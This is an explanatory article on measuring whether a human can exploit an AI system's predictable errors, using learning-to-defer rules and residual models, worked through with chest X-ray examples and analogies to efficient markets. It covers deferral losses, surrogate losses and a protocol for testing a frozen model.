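# Learning to defer and residual models as tests of whether a human can exploit an AI system's errors

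## What it means for an AI system to be efficient relative to a human

An AI system is efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if that person cannot systematically predict its errors. Testing for efficiency matters most when the system is more accurate than the person on average, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the person's judgement could still improve the result. Two kinds of algorithm can test for efficiency. Learning to defer trains a rule that decides, case by case, whether the AI system or the person answers. A residual model predicts the AI system's error from what the person can see.

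Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate, from each chest X-ray, the probability that the patient has atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. A radiologist reads the same films, and over a year the model is more accurate than she is. The hospital wants to know whether to let the model decide alone. That depends on whether she can tell beforehand which films the model will get wrong, and in which direction. She may have noticed that it underestimates the probability in films from the portable bedside machine. She may also have information from meeting the patient that the model lacks.

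*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found that a model can be more accurate than physicians on average at this kind of task, yet a physician's judgement can still improve its predictions. Human judgement improved the algorithm's predictions on a subset of nearly 30% of patients, which the researchers could identify in advance.

### Wrong, but not predictably wrong

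Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, defines the term. Epistemic efficiency, the kind that matters for an X-ray model, means that you cannot predict a directional bias in the system's estimates, though they may all be wrong. In the page's example, a superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high. Arbital's reason is that the system could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect the overestimate and correct for it. That may be plausible for a superintelligence, but someone has to check whether it holds for a chest X-ray classifier.

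An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy that person can think of. A chess program can be efficient in this way relative to a casual player, who will not find a better move than the program's by studying the board.

The main analogy is with asset prices. A share that loses a tenth of its value in a month was, in hindsight, too expensive at the start of it. Hardly anyone concludes that they could have known this at the time, because shares that looked overpriced were as likely to rise as to fall. According to Arbital, anyone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% monthly moves in large S&P 500 companies is mistaken. So prices can be wrong, sometimes badly, without anyone being able to predict the direction of the error. If an AI system is efficient relative to you, your corrections to it deserve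 at least as much scepticism as a believer in efficient markets would show towards a family member's stock tip.

Efficiency is a much stronger property than being better on average. One commenter on the Arbital page suggests reading it as roughly "smarter in every way", and the X-ray result above shows how far from efficient a system can be even when it is better on average.

### Loss, calibration and held-out data

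A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, and lower is better. A *residual* is the outcome minus the prediction, and *squared error*, the most common loss, is the square of the residual. For a model that predicts the probability of a collapsed lung, the outcome is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 if it is healthy. If the model predicts 0.7 and the lung has collapsed, the residual is +0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. If the lung is healthy, the residual is −0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. The *Brier score* is the average squared error over many probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

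The choice of loss changes which forecast scores best. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which tests combinations of radiologists and AI on chest X-rays, scores each reading by one minus the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, and subtracts a penalty whenever a human takes part. Under this score, a reader who believes the outcome has a 0.7 chance of being 1 maximizes her expected score by reporting 1. Under squared error, she does best by reporting 0.7, the probability she believes, so squared error is better suited to the question of bias.

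A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that three in ten of the films to which it gives 0.3 show a collapsed lung. A calibrated model can still make predictable errors. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to a thousand films, 500 taken with a bedside machine and 500 with the patient standing upright. If 250 of the bedside films and 50 of the upright films show a collapsed lung, the total is 300 in a thousand, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But anyone who looks at the type of film can predict that the residual will average +0.2 for bedside films and −0.2 for upright ones. Replacing 0.3 with 0.5 for bedside films and 0.1 for upright ones lowers the Brier score on these films from 0.21 to 0.17.

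*Held-out data* are cases that played no part in training. A flexible enough algorithm can find patterns in the errors on any fixed set of films, even ones due to chance, so a gain on the training films means little unless it also appears on films the algorithm has not seen. Forecasters of financial markets follow a stricter version of this rule. Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, tested a trend-following rule on the S&P 500 by fitting it to about twelve years of daily data, then adding one day at a time and refitting.

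### Efficient given which information, models and search

One person may easily foresee an AI error that another cannot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI used in clinical practice to detect blood clots in the lungs, reports that radiologists disagree with the AI in predictable ways, but that these ways vary widely between radiologists, even after years of use. A radiologist's disagreement with the AI does not mean the AI is wrong. But if radiologists differ that much in when they disagree with a model, the model could well be efficient relative to one radiologist and not to another.

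*Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2004) defines market efficiency relative to an information set, a set of forecasting models and a set of search technologies, meaning methods for choosing among the models. A market is efficient if no one can make an economic profit by trading on a forecast produced from these three. Kahra and colleagues write this condition as an expected payoff of zero from acting on the forecast, after allowing for risk and transaction costs.

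The condition for an AI system has the same form. Let Y be the outcome, f the model's prediction, and I everything the human knows before she learns the outcome. The model is epistemically efficient relative to her if the average of (Y − f) × h(I) is zero for every rule h that she could find and apply to what she knows. In the made-up example, if h is +1 for bedside films and −1 for upright ones, the average is 0.2, so the model is inefficient relative to anyone who can see the type of film and thinks to use it.

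The radiologist's information set is everything she can observe or already knows before the diagnosis is settled. She shares some of it with the model, such as the film. Some is private, such as the patient's breathing, a nurse's remark, or a recent operation missing from the model's inputs. The set also includes the model's output, since she may have learned that the model errs when it is very confident. Financial firms pay for private information. UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today’s Financial Markets is Possible* describes investment companies that sent up helicopters to gauge how much oil was in strategic reserves.

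The forecasting models are her ways of predicting the AI system's error from information. They include rules of thumb, a trained eye, and any spreadsheet she keeps. Kahra and colleagues remark that a private model is like private information, a comparison that fits clinical skill well. Two radiologists can look at the same film while only one of them knows how a faint line near the diaphragm affects the classifier.

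A person's memory also limits which models she can use. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, define a market as efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy within those resources makes a profit. A market can therefore be efficient for a day-trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with powerful computers. They prove that for any length of memory there is a market where no trader with that memory can profit, but a trader who remembers one step more can. In the simplest case, two coin flips, each +1 or −1, are followed by a third return equal to their product. A trader who remembers both flips can always predict the third return, while one who remembers only the second flip learns nothing about it. An X-ray model could have similar errors. Its predictions might be too low for bedside films of patients with a chest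 drain and upright films of patients without one, and too high for the other two combinations. Someone who checked only film type or only drains would find no bias.

The search technology is the method a person uses to find a rule for exploiting the model's errors. A radiologist who sees forty confirmed diagnoses a month and remembers the embarrassing ones is searching slowly. A research team with 100,000 labelled films and a learning algorithm searches much faster, and may find a rule that she could easily apply but would never have discovered. Whether the model is efficient relative to her depends on whether she can use the algorithm's findings. Learning to defer and residual models both give her those findings, so they test a human with statistical help.

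An AI system's efficiency relative to a human can change over time. Timmermann and Granger write that predictability can exist "locally in time", because a new forecasting technique may earn profits until others adopt it. The trend-following rule of Kahra and colleagues beat holding the index from the early 1960s to the late 1970s or early 1980s but not afterwards, though they note that either wider knowledge of the pattern or a change in the market itself could explain this. Whether a radiologist can exploit a model's errors can also change as she gains experience, when the hospital buys a new scanner, or when the vendor updates the model.

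The analogy with markets is weakest on what happens after someone finds a predictable error. In a market, traders act on the error and their trades move the price. The abstract of Timmermann and Granger's working paper *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (2002) states that stable patterns "will self-destruct" once enough investors discover them. If developers have frozen an X-ray model, its bias on bedside films will persist until somebody retrains it, however many radiologists know about it. Thousands of well-paid people also search for errors in share prices, while a hospital's model may have only a handful of users who check it in spare moments. The lack of any reported predictable error is therefore decent evidence of efficiency for the shares of a large company but weak evidence for the X-ray model, which is a good reason to run a probe.

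Tests of an AI system's efficiency share another difficulty with tests of market efficiency. Investors may earn a predictable return because they bear risk, so a market test has to assume how much return they should get for it. If returns are predictable, either the market is inefficient or the assumption is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Frahm (2013), in *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure*, sets aside the classic approach to market efficiency for this reason. A similar problem arises if the developers of an X-ray model penalised a missed collapsed lung five times as heavily as a false alarm. The model's outputs would be high by design, so a radiologist could predict the residual without having found a mistake by the developers' own standard. A test of efficiency therefore has to specify the loss beforehand, ideally the one the developers intended.

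### The two probes

Here, a *probe* is an algorithm for testing whether a model's errors can be predicted or corrected with a human's help. The baseline is always the *model alone*, frozen and deciding every case.

Learning to defer needs past cases with the model's output, the human's own answer and the true outcome. An algorithm uses these cases to learn a *deferral rule*, which some papers call a rejector or router. The rule sends each new case to the human or the model, whichever has the lower predicted loss. In the example, suppose the radiologist's readings have a Brier score of 0.20 on bedside films and 0.25 on upright ones, while the model scores 0.29 and 0.13. Overall she scores 0.225, worse than the model's 0.21. A rule that gives her the bedside films and leaves the rest to the model scores 0.165. The *deferral gain* is the fall in expected loss from the model's 0.21, here 0.045,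 and it is positive even though she is the weaker reader overall.

A residual model leaves the decision with the AI system and tries to correct its output. It predicts the signed residual from the features that the human can see, then adds that prediction to the original output. For the thousand films, it would learn to add 0.2 when the film was taken at the bedside and subtract 0.2 when it was taken upright. A related method predicts only how likely the AI system is to be wrong. In *CheXbreak* (2021), researchers built a model of this second kind for ten leading chest X-ray models, using their outputs and clinical features available at the time of prediction.

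Neither probe tests whether a human can predict the AI system's output. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists correctly predicted an AI's judgement about pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on 6 of 8 trials on average. But a radiologist who predicts that the model will call a film clear has predicted an error only if she also correctly judges that the film shows a pneumothorax.

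The probes can give different results. If the radiologist's own readings of bedside films scored 0.30, there would be no reason to defer to her, but film type would still predict the residual and the correction would still work. Or suppose the model gives 0.5 to every bedside film, which is right on average, and nothing on the film predicts the direction of its error. If the radiologist can also examine the patient, a deferral rule might gain a good deal by sending her those cases, while a residual model without the information from her examination would find nothing to correct.

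A gain on held-out films that is too large to be chance shows that a human with an algorithm's help can correct some of the model's errors. It is harder to tell whether the model is efficient relative to this radiologist when the hospital gets a *null result*, meaning that neither probe beats the model alone.

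## Hindsight gain, predictable error and exploitable error

To interpret a null result, the hospital needs to know how much a deferral rule could have gained. The number of films that the radiologist reads correctly and the model gets wrong measures the *hindsight gain*, which is what a selector would gain if it always knew which of the two was right. This is a poor guide to what a real rule could gain, because a real rule has only the information that exists before the outcome. It can gain only from *predictable errors*, those whose direction or likelihood someone could forecast from that information. An *exploitable error* is a predictable error that someone can use to improve decisions by enough to outweigh the downsides of acting on it.

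### The gain of a deferral rule

Let M be the model's loss on a case and H the human's loss on the same case. Let X be the features that the deferral rule can see, and let r(X) be 1 if the rule sends the case to the human and 0 if it leaves the case with the model. The pair's expected loss is the mean of (1 − r(X)) × M + r(X) × H, which is the kind of loss that *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) sets out to minimise. The model alone has an expected loss equal to the mean of M. Subtracting the first from the second gives

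deferral gain = mean of r(X) × (M − H).

The gain from deferring is the loss the model would have had minus the human's loss, summed over the cases that go to the human. Cases that stay with the model contribute nothing to it.

If several radiologists share the work, H has to be the average of their losses, not the loss of their average answer. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that using the loss of the average answer gives a biased estimate under squared error. Suppose two radiologists put the probability of a collapsed lung at 0.2 and 0.8 for a film that does show one. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, but their average answer of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. No patient gets the average answer, so using its loss makes deferral look better than it is.

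Asking a human also takes time and money, and c is this cost in the same units as the loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, then c = 0.1 means that asking is as bad as a tenth of an error. The gain after costs is the mean of r(X) × (M − H − c).

A rule must treat cases with identical features alike. Let d(X) be the mean of M − H over all cases with features X. Deferring one of these cases gains d(X) − c on average, so the best rule defers exactly when d(X) is greater than c, and its gain is the mean of max(0, d(X) − c). Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, call this Chow's rule and state it for a frozen model, as in a probe.

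Okati and colleagues derive the best rule for a human who can take only a limited share of the cases. It still compares d(X) with a threshold, which rises until the human's workload fits the limit. They also prove that if the human has a lower average loss than the model on some group of cases, a deferral rule exists that beats the model alone. This holds even when the model is the best one its developers could have trained to decide every case.

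The hindsight gain is the mean of max(0, M − H). If there is no penalty for asking the human, the best rule's gain is the mean of max(0, d(X)). This can't be larger than the hindsight gain, because the rule's gain averages the human's wins and losses over cases that look alike, whereas the hindsight gain leaves out every case where the human does worse. The two gains are equal only if, within each group of cases that look alike, one party never does worse than the other.

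### A large hindsight gain with nothing to exploit

Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer yes, and gets 90% right. A human gets 80% right. Their errors are independent of each other and of every observable feature. Both are right on 7,200 questions, only the model on 1,800, only the human on 800, and neither on 200. A selector with hindsight would be right on 9,800, or 98%, so the hindsight gain over the model alone is eight percentage points.

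The best usable rule gains nothing. The model is wrong 10% of the time and the human 20%, whatever the features, so d(X) is −0.1 everywhere and the rule should never defer. Seeing both answers before choosing doesn't help either. The two disagree on 2,600 questions and the model is right on 1,800 of them (69%), so the rule should side with the model whenever they disagree. The model is therefore efficient relative to this human, even though the human correctly answered 800 of the 1,000 questions the model got wrong.

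The hindsight gain in this example doesn't require any skill. A fair coin in place of the human would be right on about half of the model's 1,000 errors, and a selector with hindsight would reach 95% accuracy. Disagreement between a person and a model is therefore not evidence that the model is inefficient, and neither is "room for complementarity" in the sense of cases where only the person is right.

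The gap is also large in real data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, on questions that included science, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 held-out questions, the AI system was right on 68.9% and a majority vote of the people on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI system wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a selector with hindsight would have reached about 77.8%. Rules that chose between the two based on their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI system alone.

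Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the AI system's confidence, which was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers. Even on the questions where the AI system was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so d(X) was negative there too and low confidence was not a good reason to defer. But these rules used little beyond confidence scores and question type, and a rule with better features might have gained more.

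*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges people in hindsight by whether they followed the AI's recommendation when it was correct and rejected it when it was not. Under this definition, someone who always follows a model that is right 90% of the time relies on it too much in the other 10% of cases, even if nothing distinguished those cases beforehand. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the human's and the model's recommendations, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. It measures how much this decision-maker improves on always following either the human or the model, whichever is better overall. When the model is better overall and asking the human is free, that improvement is the best possible deferral gain.

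*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) instead measures complementarity against an oracle that picks the best available prediction on each case, because a combination can have a lower average loss than every member of a team and still do worse on every case than the best member's answer for that case. The oracle is a fair measure of how far a team is from perfect selection, but a bad test of efficiency, because a deferral rule that beats the model alone by several points would still fall short of it.

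### A predictable error worth one percentage point

Now suppose that the model is still right on 90% of the 10,000 questions and the human on 80%, but that the model is right on only 60% of a group of 500 questions that anyone can recognise in advance. The model is then right on about 91.6% of the other 9,500. The human is right on 80% of the questions in both groups.

For the 500 questions, d(X) is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and for the others it is negative. The best rule hands over the 500 questions, which raises the number of right answers among them from 300 to 400. Accuracy over all 10,000 questions rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, from 90% to 91%. A probe needs a fairly large sample to detect a gain of this size.

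If the human's errors are again independent of the model's, she is right on 80% of the model's 1,000 errors, so a selector with hindsight reaches 98%, as before. Model accuracy, human accuracy and hindsight gain are the same in both examples, but the model is efficient relative to the human in only one of them. Only the features of the errors distinguish the two examples.

### When asking costs more than the error

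Suppose each wrong answer costs the hospital £200 and each question sent to the human costs £50, so c is 50/200 = 0.25. Handing over the 500 questions avoids 100 errors and saves £20,000, but the human's time costs £25,000. Since d(X) is 0.2, which is less than c, the best rule never defers and its gain is zero.

The error is as predictable as before, since everyone still knows which 500 questions the model is weak on and that it will get about 40% of them wrong. Because the human can predict these errors, the model is still not efficient relative to her, but the hospital can't profit by asking her. If her time cost £10 per question instead, the same rule would save £15,000 after costs, without any change in the model or in what anyone knew about it. The developers might also exploit the error more cheaply by collecting more questions of this type and retraining the model. Whether an error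 is exploitable therefore depends on the available actions and their prices.

Economists have long distinguished predictability from exploitability. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, describes a strong version of market efficiency, in which prices fully reflect all available information, and a weaker one, in which the profits from acting on information don't exceed the costs. He considers the strong version "surely false", because information and trading always cost something, but keeps it as a benchmark so that he doesn't have to decide which costs are reasonable. He reports that early tests often found signs that past returns predict daily, weekly and monthly returns, but economists typically still treated the market as efficient because the predictable part was less than 1% of the variance for individual stocks. For a probe, the same approach means reporting the gain before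 costs and letting each user subtract their own cost c.

Even when costs are not an obstacle, a person may have no way to act on an error they can predict. Someone who can tell that houses in a town are overpriced usually can't profit from the coming fall in prices, since there is no practical way to sell a house short. Similarly, a radiologist who has spotted a weakness in the model can't exploit it if the hospital's rules don't allow her to override the model.

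### Errors that are hard to classify

Suppose the radiologist looks at a film and the model's output and feels that something is wrong, but can't say what. If the output is the probability of a yes-or-no event, a reliable feeling often indicates whether that probability is too high or too low. Say that, over many films where the model gives 0.95 and she has this feeling, only 60% show a collapsed lung. The residual then averages −0.35, and replacing 0.95 with 0.6 lowers the average squared error by 0.35², or about 0.12. If the model gives 0.5 and half of the films where she has this feeling show a collapsed lung, her feeling adds nothing, because an output of 0.5 already expresses complete uncertainty.

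When a question has many possible answers, such as which of forty bacteria caused an infection, predicting that the model's answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The hospital gains from the prediction only if it can send the case to a person or a laboratory test whose expected loss is lower than the model's by more than c.

A person's confidence that the model is wrong is not enough to justify overriding it. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a human and a model that both give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed method of combining the two probabilities into a yes or no. They prove that unless the method essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the worse of the two in some situations. The exception is when one party is completely certain, since a calibrated forecaster who gives a probability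 of 0 or 1 is always right.

To see why 95% confidence isn't enough, suppose the radiologist gives each of 1,000 films a 95% chance of showing a collapsed lung, and 950 of them do, so she is calibrated. The model agrees with her on 940 films, all of which show one. It calls the other 60 healthy and is right about 50 of them, so she is right on only 10 of the 60 films where they disagree, despite being 95% confident about each. Her objections are evidence of a predictable error only if she has usually been right on the films where she objected.

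A person may also know the direction of an error but not its size. Suppose she knows that a model's estimates are too low on average, by some amount b. Adding a positive correction a to every estimate changes the average squared error by a² − 2ab, which is a reduction when a is less than 2b. A small enough correction therefore always helps, but she needs some idea of b to know how small. If she is sure that b is at least 0.05, adding 0.05 lowers the average squared error by at least 0.0025. The model fails Arbital's test of epistemic efficiency, since she can predict a directional bias. The error is exploitable only if it is large enough for the reduction to justify making the correction.

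"Too low" can also mean below the outcome in most cases or below it on average. Suppose the outcome is 1 above the estimate in 60% of cases and 2 below it in the other 40%. The estimate is too low in most cases, but the average residual is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so raising the estimate would increase the mean squared error. A small increase would reduce the mean absolute error, because it would bring the estimate closer to the outcome in 60% of cases.

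Some predictable errors don't change any decision, so a person can sometimes improve a model's forecasts without improving the decisions based on them. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of whether to take an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes have no loss. Taking the umbrella is best when the probability of rain is above one third. If a model's forecast is 0.5 and a person knows that the right probability is 0.7, she can predict the error, and correcting it lowers the expected squared error by 0.04. But she takes the umbrella either way, so the correction doesn't reduce her expected loss. If the forecast is 0.25 and the right probability is 0.45, she takes the umbrella only after the correction, which lowers her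 expected loss from 45 to 27.5.

Information that changes no decision alone may change one in combination with other information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a very rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability, where a doctor and an AI system have independent evidence. If 1% of patients have the disease, the threshold for treatment is 50%, and each party has evidence that is twenty times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, then each alone arrives at a probability of about 17% and would not treat. Someone with both pieces of evidence would arrive at about 80% and would treat.

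Neither a deferral rule nor a selector with hindsight gains anything on such a patient, because the doctor and the model make the same recommendation. The doctor's evidence is still valuable, but only to a method that combines it with the model's evidence.

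## Learning to defer: a trained rule that hands cases to a human

The best deferral rule hands a case to the human when d(X), the model's average loss minus the human's on cases with the same features, is greater than the penalty for asking. Nobody knows d(X) beforehand, so learning to defer uses past cases to estimate where it is large enough. The hospital can then apply the resulting rule to new films.

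### The data and the deferral loss

For each past case, the algorithm needs the features x, the human's answer m and the outcome y. It doesn't need to know about any information outside x that the radiologist may have used, such as the patient's breathing. If examining the patient makes her right on 80% of bedside films, the algorithm can learn that rate from her record, which is enough to decide who should take the next film. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that this private information may let her beat even a model that makes the best possible use of x.

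When answers are either right or wrong, the *deferral loss* is the share of cases that the pair gets wrong. It is the mean of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

where h(x) is the model's answer, r(x) is 1 if the rule defers, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This is the pair's expected loss with M and H limited to 0 and 1.

When the model and the deferral rule can both be chosen, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, derives the best possible pair, known as the Bayes rule. The model picks the most probable class for each x, and the rule defers if the human's chance of being right, given x, is at least as high as the probability of that class. If 70% of films with certain features show a collapsed lung, the best model predicts "collapsed" and is right 70% of the time. Deferring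 lowers the loss only if the radiologist is right on more than 70% of such films.

A frozen model may not pick the most probable class. Suppose it calls these films healthy and is right on 30% of them, while the radiologist is right on 60%. The hospital should send her the films, although it would leave them to the model if the model made better use of the same features. With a frozen model, the rule has to compare her chance of being right with this particular model's. A deferral gain therefore doesn't always mean that the human knows something the features don't contain, because she may only be making up for the model's poor training.

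### From refusing to deferring

Learning to defer grew out of work on models that can decline to answer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this work to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1957 and 1970. In *rejection learning*, a model incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines, regardless of who handles the case afterwards.

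Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for declining a case with the loss incurred by the human who takes over. In their example, a model detects melanomas without pigment poorly, has low confidence on them, and so declines to judge them. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They prove that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when the human's loss is the same on every case.

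The experiments used partly synthetic data because records of real decisions were hard to get. The simulated human was accurate and had extra information in one experiment, heavily biased in another, and inconsistent and less accurate overall than the model in a third. Learning to defer improved the accuracy or the fairness of the combined system, including when the human was biased or inconsistent.

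The simplest version in Madras and colleagues learns two thresholds for an existing model and defers whenever the model's output falls between them. If an X-ray model gives 0.3 to every film, bedside or upright, this rule can only defer on all of them or none. A more flexible version also uses the input x, so it can learn that the human's accuracy varies with the type of film.

Madras and colleagues suggest that developers could train on many people's decisions, since people tend to make similar errors. Pooled decisions may be good enough for deployment, but they describe only a typical radiologist, so testing whether a model is efficient relative to one particular radiologist requires her own answers.

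### Why the loss needs a surrogate

Developers usually train a model by changing its parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss provides no such direction, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Occasionally the change flips a decision and the loss jumps. Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss is also computationally hard to minimise by other means.

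The usual solution is to train on a *surrogate*, a smooth loss that is easier to minimise. A surrogate is *consistent* if, with unlimited data and a choice among all possible functions, the model and rule that minimise it also minimise the deferral loss.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over to the human" as one more class. For a question with K possible answers, a network produces K + 1 scores, g₁ to g_K for the answers and g_D for deferring. A function called softmax turns them into shares that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. With q for the shares, the surrogate on one case is

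−log q_y − [m = y] × log q_D.

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the share of the correct answer rises. The second term applies only if the human was right and falls as the share for deferring rises. The trained rule defers when g_D is at least as high as every other score.

To see why this works, take all the cases with the same features. Let pᵢ be the probability that answer i is correct and a the probability that the human is right. The average surrogate loss is then −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K) − a log q_D. It is lowest when the shares are proportional to their weights, pᵢ and a, so qᵢ = pᵢ/(1 + a) and q_D = a/(1 + a). The denominators are equal, so deferring has the largest share exactly when a is larger than every pᵢ, as in the Bayes rule.

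For the films with a 70% chance of a collapsed lung, if the radiologist is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39 for "collapsed", 0.17 for "healthy" and 0.44 for deferring, so the rule defers. If she is right 60% of the time, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the rule predicts "collapsed".

### Newer surrogates

This surrogate gives an estimate of the human's chance of being right, a = q_D/(1 − q_D). Training does not prevent q_D from exceeding one half, so the estimate can exceed 1. For example, a q_D of 0.6 gives the human a 150% chance of being right.

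In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trace this and other problems to the competition between answers and experts for shares of the same total. The problems get worse with more experts. Each expert who was right adds a term to the loss, so a case that six of eight experts get right has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy, and the choice of who answers matters least for them.

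Their own surrogate, which they call decoupled, separates the two estimates. A softmax over the answers gives shares p, and a separate output u between 0 and 1 estimates the human's chance of being right. With one human, the loss is

−log p_y − λ × (t log u + (1 − t) log(1 − u)),

where t is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much weight the second part gets. The rule defers when u is higher than the largest p. Training thus consists of two ordinary tasks, predicting the outcome and predicting whether the human will get it right. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the surrogate is consistent. With 32 simulated and largely redundant experts on a standard set of small photographs, it reached 91.9% accuracy, against 90.8% for the classifier alone. It was the only one of the six surrogates they compared that beat the classifier alone for every number of experts they tried.

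An earlier method also estimated the two quantities separately, and Mozannar and Sontag criticised it because the model can't adapt to the human's strengths and weaknesses. That objection doesn't apply to a probe, where the model is frozen anyway.

Soen and colleagues designed a method for frozen models. They reweight the data towards the cases the model handles well, separately reweight it towards the cases the human handles well, and defer a case if it is sufficiently more typical of the human's reweighted data than of the model's. One version of the method reproduces Chow's rule. Users can change how many cases go to the human by moving a threshold, without retraining the rule, which helps if the hospital doesn't yet know how much of the radiologist's time it can spare.

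Another extension lets the system also choose what extra information the expert receives. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study a system that picks an expert and a source of advice, such as a search result or additional records, before seeing the advice. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, including no advice, that gives the lowest total of expected errors and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

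They show that an obvious surrogate can choose the wrong combination of expert and advice. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. A surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice can give the first expert a score of 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.6 and the second 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.4. Lower is better, so it picks the second expert. The first expert's high loss with advice raises its score, even though the best choice doesn't use that advice.

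Their alternative starts from the errors of one reference expert who gets no advice. If that expert is wrong 20% of the time, and another option is wrong on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Training can therefore use records for which nobody obtained the advice. A hospital could use this approach to test whether its radiologist would beat the model on some films if she also had the patient's previous scan.

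Consistency is a guarantee that holds only with unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of functions. When the family of rules is restricted, a consistent surrogate can miss a good rule in that family, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes. Several recent surrogates, including those in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), are designed to avoid this.

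### Training the model together with the rule

Many of these methods train the model and the rule together. Mozannar and Sontag explain why with an example in which the data contain two groups of cases, the human is perfect on one of them, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. Training it with the rule lets it concentrate on the group where the human is weak.

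Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, measured the effect of training a model together with the policy that decides when to ask a human. In their baseline, they trained the model by itself, froze it, and then built the policy. They compared the two methods on Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes, using one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 as the truth. They also used 127 slides of lymph nodes that pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. The loss was the error rate plus a penalty for asking the human.

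For one family of methods, joint training on Galaxy Zoo lowered the loss by an average of 39% with the simplest networks and about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average reductions ranged from nearly nothing to about 5%. The benefit was greatest for models with little capacity, which can do well on some cases only by doing worse on others.

These gains are hard to interpret as a test because joint training changes the model's errors. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were on 10% of the slides. On those slides, the model trained by itself had an error rate of 0.29, and the jointly trained model made no errors. But the jointly trained model did worse on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. On Galaxy Zoo, the jointly trained model was worse on one class by itself but better on that class with human help.

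A hospital can't use joint training to learn whether its current X-ray model is efficient relative to its radiologist, because the training replaces that model. If the hospital compares the new model and radiologist together with the old model, some of the gain may come from retraining. If it compares them with the new model alone, the gain looks too large, because joint training has made the new model worse at the cases that go to the radiologist.

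### Freezing the model: the probe

If the model is frozen, the deferral gain describes the system the hospital actually has. Mao calls this the two-stage setting and justifies it by practical need, and Soen and colleagues add that retraining large models can be prohibitively expensive. A test of efficiency requires a frozen model even if retraining is cheap.

1. Freeze the model, including its final layer and any thresholds. Decide on the loss and the cost of asking the human.
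2. Collect cases that the model did not train on. For every case, record the features, the model's output, the human's own answer and the outcome.
3. Split the cases at random into a training set and a held-out set, keeping all the films of one patient in the same set.
4. Train the deferral rule on the training set only, setting aside part of it to choose between versions of the rule.
5. Apply the chosen rule once to the held-out set. Average the gain over all held-out cases and report it with a confidence interval.

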